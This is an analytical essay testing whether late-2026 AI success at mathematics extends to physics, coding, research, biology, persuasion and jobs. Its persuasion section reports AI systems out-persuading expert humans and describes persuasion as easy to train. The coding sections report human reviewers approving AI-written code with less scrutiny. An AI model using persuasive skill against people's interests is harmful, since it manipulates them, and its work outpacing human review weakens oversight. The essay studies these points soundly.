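If mathematics is a good proxy for general capability, the AI systems that mastered the hardest tier of FrontierMath by September 2026 should have become much better at other work too. Where they didn't, that is evidence against the proxy claim if they can't tell promising questions from dull ones, but not if their good ideas have yet to be tested in a laboratory.

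### One model on five tests

GPT-6 Astra is the easiest model to compare across fields, because the public can use it and several groups tested it soon after its release in September. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude, which outsiders can't test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can do tasks on a computer, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out.

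| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| TheoPhysEval | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| OpenProblemBench | 14.0% |

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from running the same model with different software. OpenAI quotes the higher score, which depends on features it designed to manage the text the model works with. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, got the lower score with the standard software it uses to compare models. Even the lower score, 62.7%, is far above the best model's score of about 0.5% when the test came out in March. So AI systems improved suddenly in 2026 at more than mathematics, although games, like proof assistants, give immediate feedback on whether an attempt has worked.

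Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable. Astra may be worse at using a computer than at mathematics, or the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 may be harder. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% on the same test and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40. Astra also failed about a fifth fewer tasks. That is solid progress from one model to the next, but Astra still fails far more often than it does on FrontierMath.

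Those failures add up in ordinary work. If a job consists of five such tasks and the failures are independent, Astra completes the whole job with probability

$$0.726^5 \approx 0.20$$

or 20%. A mathematician can let a model try a proof again until Lean accepts it, but an office worker may not notice that the model has booked the wrong flight. These tasks involve no slow experiments, and the computer responds almost immediately, so the failures look mainly like missing ability.

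### More code than finished products

Outside mathematics, software is the field with the most automatic checks, and AI models now write a great deal of it. Programmers usually propose changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by completed pull requests per engineer.

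The company had nearly reached the target by April 2026, when about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. The extra pull requests were larger than before, and at most a fifth of the increase came from working more days. The company put no limits on AI use, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

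The company's reviewers did not speed up in the same way. Each had about twice as many pull requests, and they increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, though some software faults take years to appear. The gains were also concentrated in newer code, with barely any in old code, possibly because the model lacked information about old code that often only the people who wrote it have, such as the reasons behind it.

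Doubling the number of pull requests may not double the amount of useful software. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The models could evidently write the code, so the obstacles were probably in other work, such as reviewing the code, testing it with users and deciding what to build.

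People working on AI face some of the same difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it. If AI research speeds up as much as Yudkowsky and Wang expect, human checking may be one of the first things to fall behind.

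It is less clear whether models can do the research as well as the programming. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. The agents could run their own experiments, so they more likely failed because they lacked research judgement than because experiments were slow. But two papers are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and both models are older than Astra.

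### Physics problems with known answers

The physics test is the closest match to FrontierMath. Its problems were meant to be solvable by a leading specialist in about a day, with answers that a model could neither guess nor look up. One problem requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The change is simple, but the resulting equations can't be solved exactly on paper, and a co-author of the original paper took about a day to solve them by computer. Two of the weaker models found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

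With internet access, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of less than three dollars each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five models solved 21. Without it, Astra and Opus both solved 46, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the research literature.

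The physicists who set the problems at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a score but never lower it. This bias probably made little difference, since a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number as a physicist by chance. The larger uncertainty comes from having only 50 problems and one attempt at each. A score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%.

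Progress in physics was as abrupt as in mathematics. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that the best models had solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results from September. It adds that the professor behind the test does not plan another one, because the contributors have already supplied the hardest problems they could. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts regrade the models' answers and also found that leading physics benchmarks were close to saturation.

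This is good evidence for the proxy claim, at least within theoretical science. Someone who predicted in September that a model near the top of FrontierMath would be excellent at physics calculations would have been right. But such calculations are largely mathematics, so the success does not show how far the skill extends beyond mathematics.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Astra's score drops from 98% to 14.0% on OpenProblemBench, where the problems have no known answers. The 14.0% is uncertain because four AI models judged the solutions without reference answers. Open problems are also harder on average, for people as well as machines. Even so, solving 14% of problems that experts had left unsolved would have seemed extraordinary a year earlier.

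Chandra and colleagues give another reason why their test overstates the models' research ability. Physicists have to construct theories, decide what to ask of them, and turn those questions into calculations before they have a problem like those in the test. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting, and in the team's experience current models are bad at changing direction like this. When asked to suggest new problems, the models concentrated on details that people would probably find dull. The team stresses that it can't quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

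In January 2026, the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger took a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, to OpenAI. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), he chose one that several physicists had failed to solve but that he understood well enough to state clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger's team then spent a week checking the proof by hand and writing it up. The models solved the problem, but choosing one that was hard, worthwhile and ready for a solution took years of human experience.

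This gap is harder for Wang to explain than the failures in office work. He attributes the remaining shortfall to missing context and know-how, but models that have memorised much of the physics literature, and can look up the rest, still seem to choose poor problems. He could reply that taste in problems is know-how that physicists pass on in conversation and never write down. Developers could test this by training a model on recordings of researchers discussing what to work on next.

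### The Standard Model on a lattice

The Standard Model describes the known elementary particles and three of the four forces between them. When the forces are too strong for the usual approximations, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice. This works very well for the strong force. The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and for about fifty years nobody found a generally accepted way to represent this difference on a lattice without breaking a basic symmetry of the theory.

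Craig (2026) offers what he calls a "candidate" definition in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*. In his approach, every configuration of the force fields has an angle, called a phase, that the theory does not fix. Physicists have to choose phases that vary smoothly and return to the same value after any closed loop of changes to the fields. A careless choice leads to a mismatch, much as someone who travels around the world and adjusts her watch at every time zone comes home with the wrong date unless she also allows for the date line. Martin Lüscher solved the problem for the simplest kind of force in the 1990s. Craig extends Lüscher's solution by comparing the lattice with finer and finer ones.

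Craig, a physicist who is spending a year at OpenAI, proposed the strategy. He revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, and Astra then led the work on the proof. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, notes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Craig had apparently never published on lattice theories before. Astra seems to have supplied much of the specialist skill that he would once have needed from a collaborator.

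Woit calls the result a modest advance, although he did not check the details. He thinks the approach had stalled for good reasons and that the underlying problem needs a much deeper idea than current models can provide. Craig himself describes the result as "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Physicists still have to show that the theory behaves properly as the lattice spacing shrinks to zero, which is a mathematical problem that does not depend on an experiment.

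### The disputed theory of quantum gravity

Five days after the release of the Riemann proof, a much bolder claim appeared in physics. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and physicists have never agreed on how to combine it with quantum mechanics. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a way to combine them for empty space. Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, developed the theory with Astra, using about 400 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

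One of his calculations gives a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the usual approximation gives an infinite one. He also derives the known formula for the entropy of a black hole and recovers Einstein's equations, with the first quantum corrections, at low energies.

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim disputes nearly all of this. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, objects first to the general method, which starts from a classical theory and converts its quantities into quantum ones. In classical physics, position $x$ times momentum $p$ is the same as $p$ times $x$. In quantum physics the order matters:

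$$xp - px = i\hbar$$

where $\hbar$ is a constant of nature and $i$ is the square root of −1. The classical quantity $x^2p^2$ could therefore become $xp^2x$, or the average of $x^2p^2$ and $p^2x^2$. Both look reasonable, but they differ by $\hbar^2$, and the classical theory gives no hint which is right. For gravity, such choices can lead to different theories.

Oppenheim also objects to what the preprint assumes. He argues that it imposes the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies all the axioms. The preprint claims that a limited region of space has only finitely many independent quantum states, but in his reading the proof is circular, because it assumes that a certain quantity is finite, which is true only if the claim is true. He adds that the derivation of Einstein's equations relies on a mathematical object that the preprint never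 constructs.

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21, and judged that the preprint solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and does not address the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of their work, and he has a rival theory. He does consider the classical part of the preprint sound.

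According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, Woit dismissed the preprint as worthless and a publicity stunt, while the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri pointed out that it contains work that would have taken years before AI. Both could be right, since a model can correctly carry out an enormous calculation from assumptions that were never justified. In Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), Chandrasekaran himself leaves it to the scientist to choose the question and the physical assumptions, and to judge how important the answer is.

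The Riemann proof and the gravity preprint appeared in the same week, and each came from an expert working with a leading model. People knew within a day that the proof was correct. Physicists have no equivalent of Lean, as Oppenheim says, and even a formal check of every equation would only show that the conclusions follow from the axioms. Experiments would have to test whether nature obeys those axioms, but the direct effects of quantum gravity are far too small for present instruments to measure. Most of Oppenheim's objections, however, are to gaps in the reasoning, which more data would not fill.

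### Enzymes and drugs

Biologists, unlike physicists studying quantum gravity, can usually run the experiments they need, but each one takes time. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

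If the group is right, Claude may have contributed a useful interpretation, but it started from observations that people had spent years collecting. Nobody could have deduced from axioms that an unknown enzyme existed. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, argues more generally that scientists have to come across a mountain, a cell or a society before they can ask how it works, and that a model can't predict what a new experiment will show.

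Tests in patients take even longer. Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the few AI-designed drugs with published trial results. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of about 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the drug still needs a larger trial. It came from software built for drug discovery, so its success is not evidence that a model good at mathematics would be good at medicine.

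### Persuasion

AI systems have also become good at persuasion, a task without exact answers. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it, because they were writing about acts against people's own interests, and many people are glad to have given to a good cause. Persuading someone to hand over their savings or vote for a candidate they despise could be much harder.

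Persuasion also fits poorly with the evolutionary argument about which skills machines should master first, since winning allies and changing minds must have helped our ancestors a great deal. But persuasion, like mathematics, has results that are easy to check. Although no program can judge whether an argument about immigration is fair, anyone can count how many people donated after reading it. A developer could collect thousands of such results in a day, so persuasion may be one of the easier human skills to train.

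### Profits and jobs

Economic evidence takes the longest to appear, because companies have to adopt a model before it can affect their accounts. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Effects on jobs are easier to see among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found, also in August, that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they saw no widespread displacement. Employers may be using AI for the simpler tasks they once gave to beginners.

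These figures predate Astra and the model behind the Riemann proof. At most, they show that a year of rapid improvement in mathematics had not yet brought a comparable change in the economy. Slow adoption explains much of that, but the 20% chance of finishing a five-task job suggests that a lack of ability may explain some of it too.

### Which predictions about the order came true

AI progress has mostly followed the order Defector proposed, from deductive fields to inductive ones. Results in theoretical computer science came soon after those in mathematics. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof concerning an algebraic relative of P versus NP on 23 November. AI systems succeeded at physics calculations at about the same time as the hardest mathematics benchmarks, but they are well behind in producing new physical theories and biological discoveries.

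Persuasion, which is very unlike deduction, is the exception. Wei's rule that AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to verify explains it better, since donations are easy to count. The rule also explains why a model can do a physics calculation almost perfectly but struggle to choose which one to do, because a researcher may not know for years whether a problem was worth the effort.

AI systems have largely mastered pure mathematics, the first step in Lovre's forecast. The rejected results in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems had not mastered machine-learning research, the second step, by July. The available evidence doesn't show how long everything else would take.

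Wang's prediction fits the results least well so far. If a single scale of difficulty covered every field, office tasks should already be trivial for a model that could help prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Astra, a model of the same generation, fails more than a quarter of them. Wang can reply that such failures come from poor software and unfamiliar programs rather than a lack of intelligence. But if he explains every failure outside mathematics this way, no result could show that he was wrong.

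### The defence that these systems are not superintelligent

Supporters of the early-solution claim can reply that it is about superintelligence, and that a system that can't reliably carry out tasks on a computer isn't superintelligent. Such a system's failures in other fields therefore can't refute a prediction about what a superintelligence would do.

The answer is sound. But if the systems of 2026 are not superintelligences, then a system can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture in mathematics, long before it becomes one. Anyone who gives this answer therefore can't also treat the proof as a sign that superintelligence has arrived. They can still argue that superintelligence is close, but they need evidence from other fields.

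Wang can't rely on this defence, because he applied his argument to current systems. He can fairly ask for more time, since the Riemann proof was only about two weeks old at the beginning of December, and no drug that a model designed in November could have finished a trial by then. But lack of time doesn't explain the failures in computer use, where a developer can test a new model in an afternoon. If Wang is right that intelligence is no longer the obstacle, better tools and training should remove most of those failures within a few generations of models.
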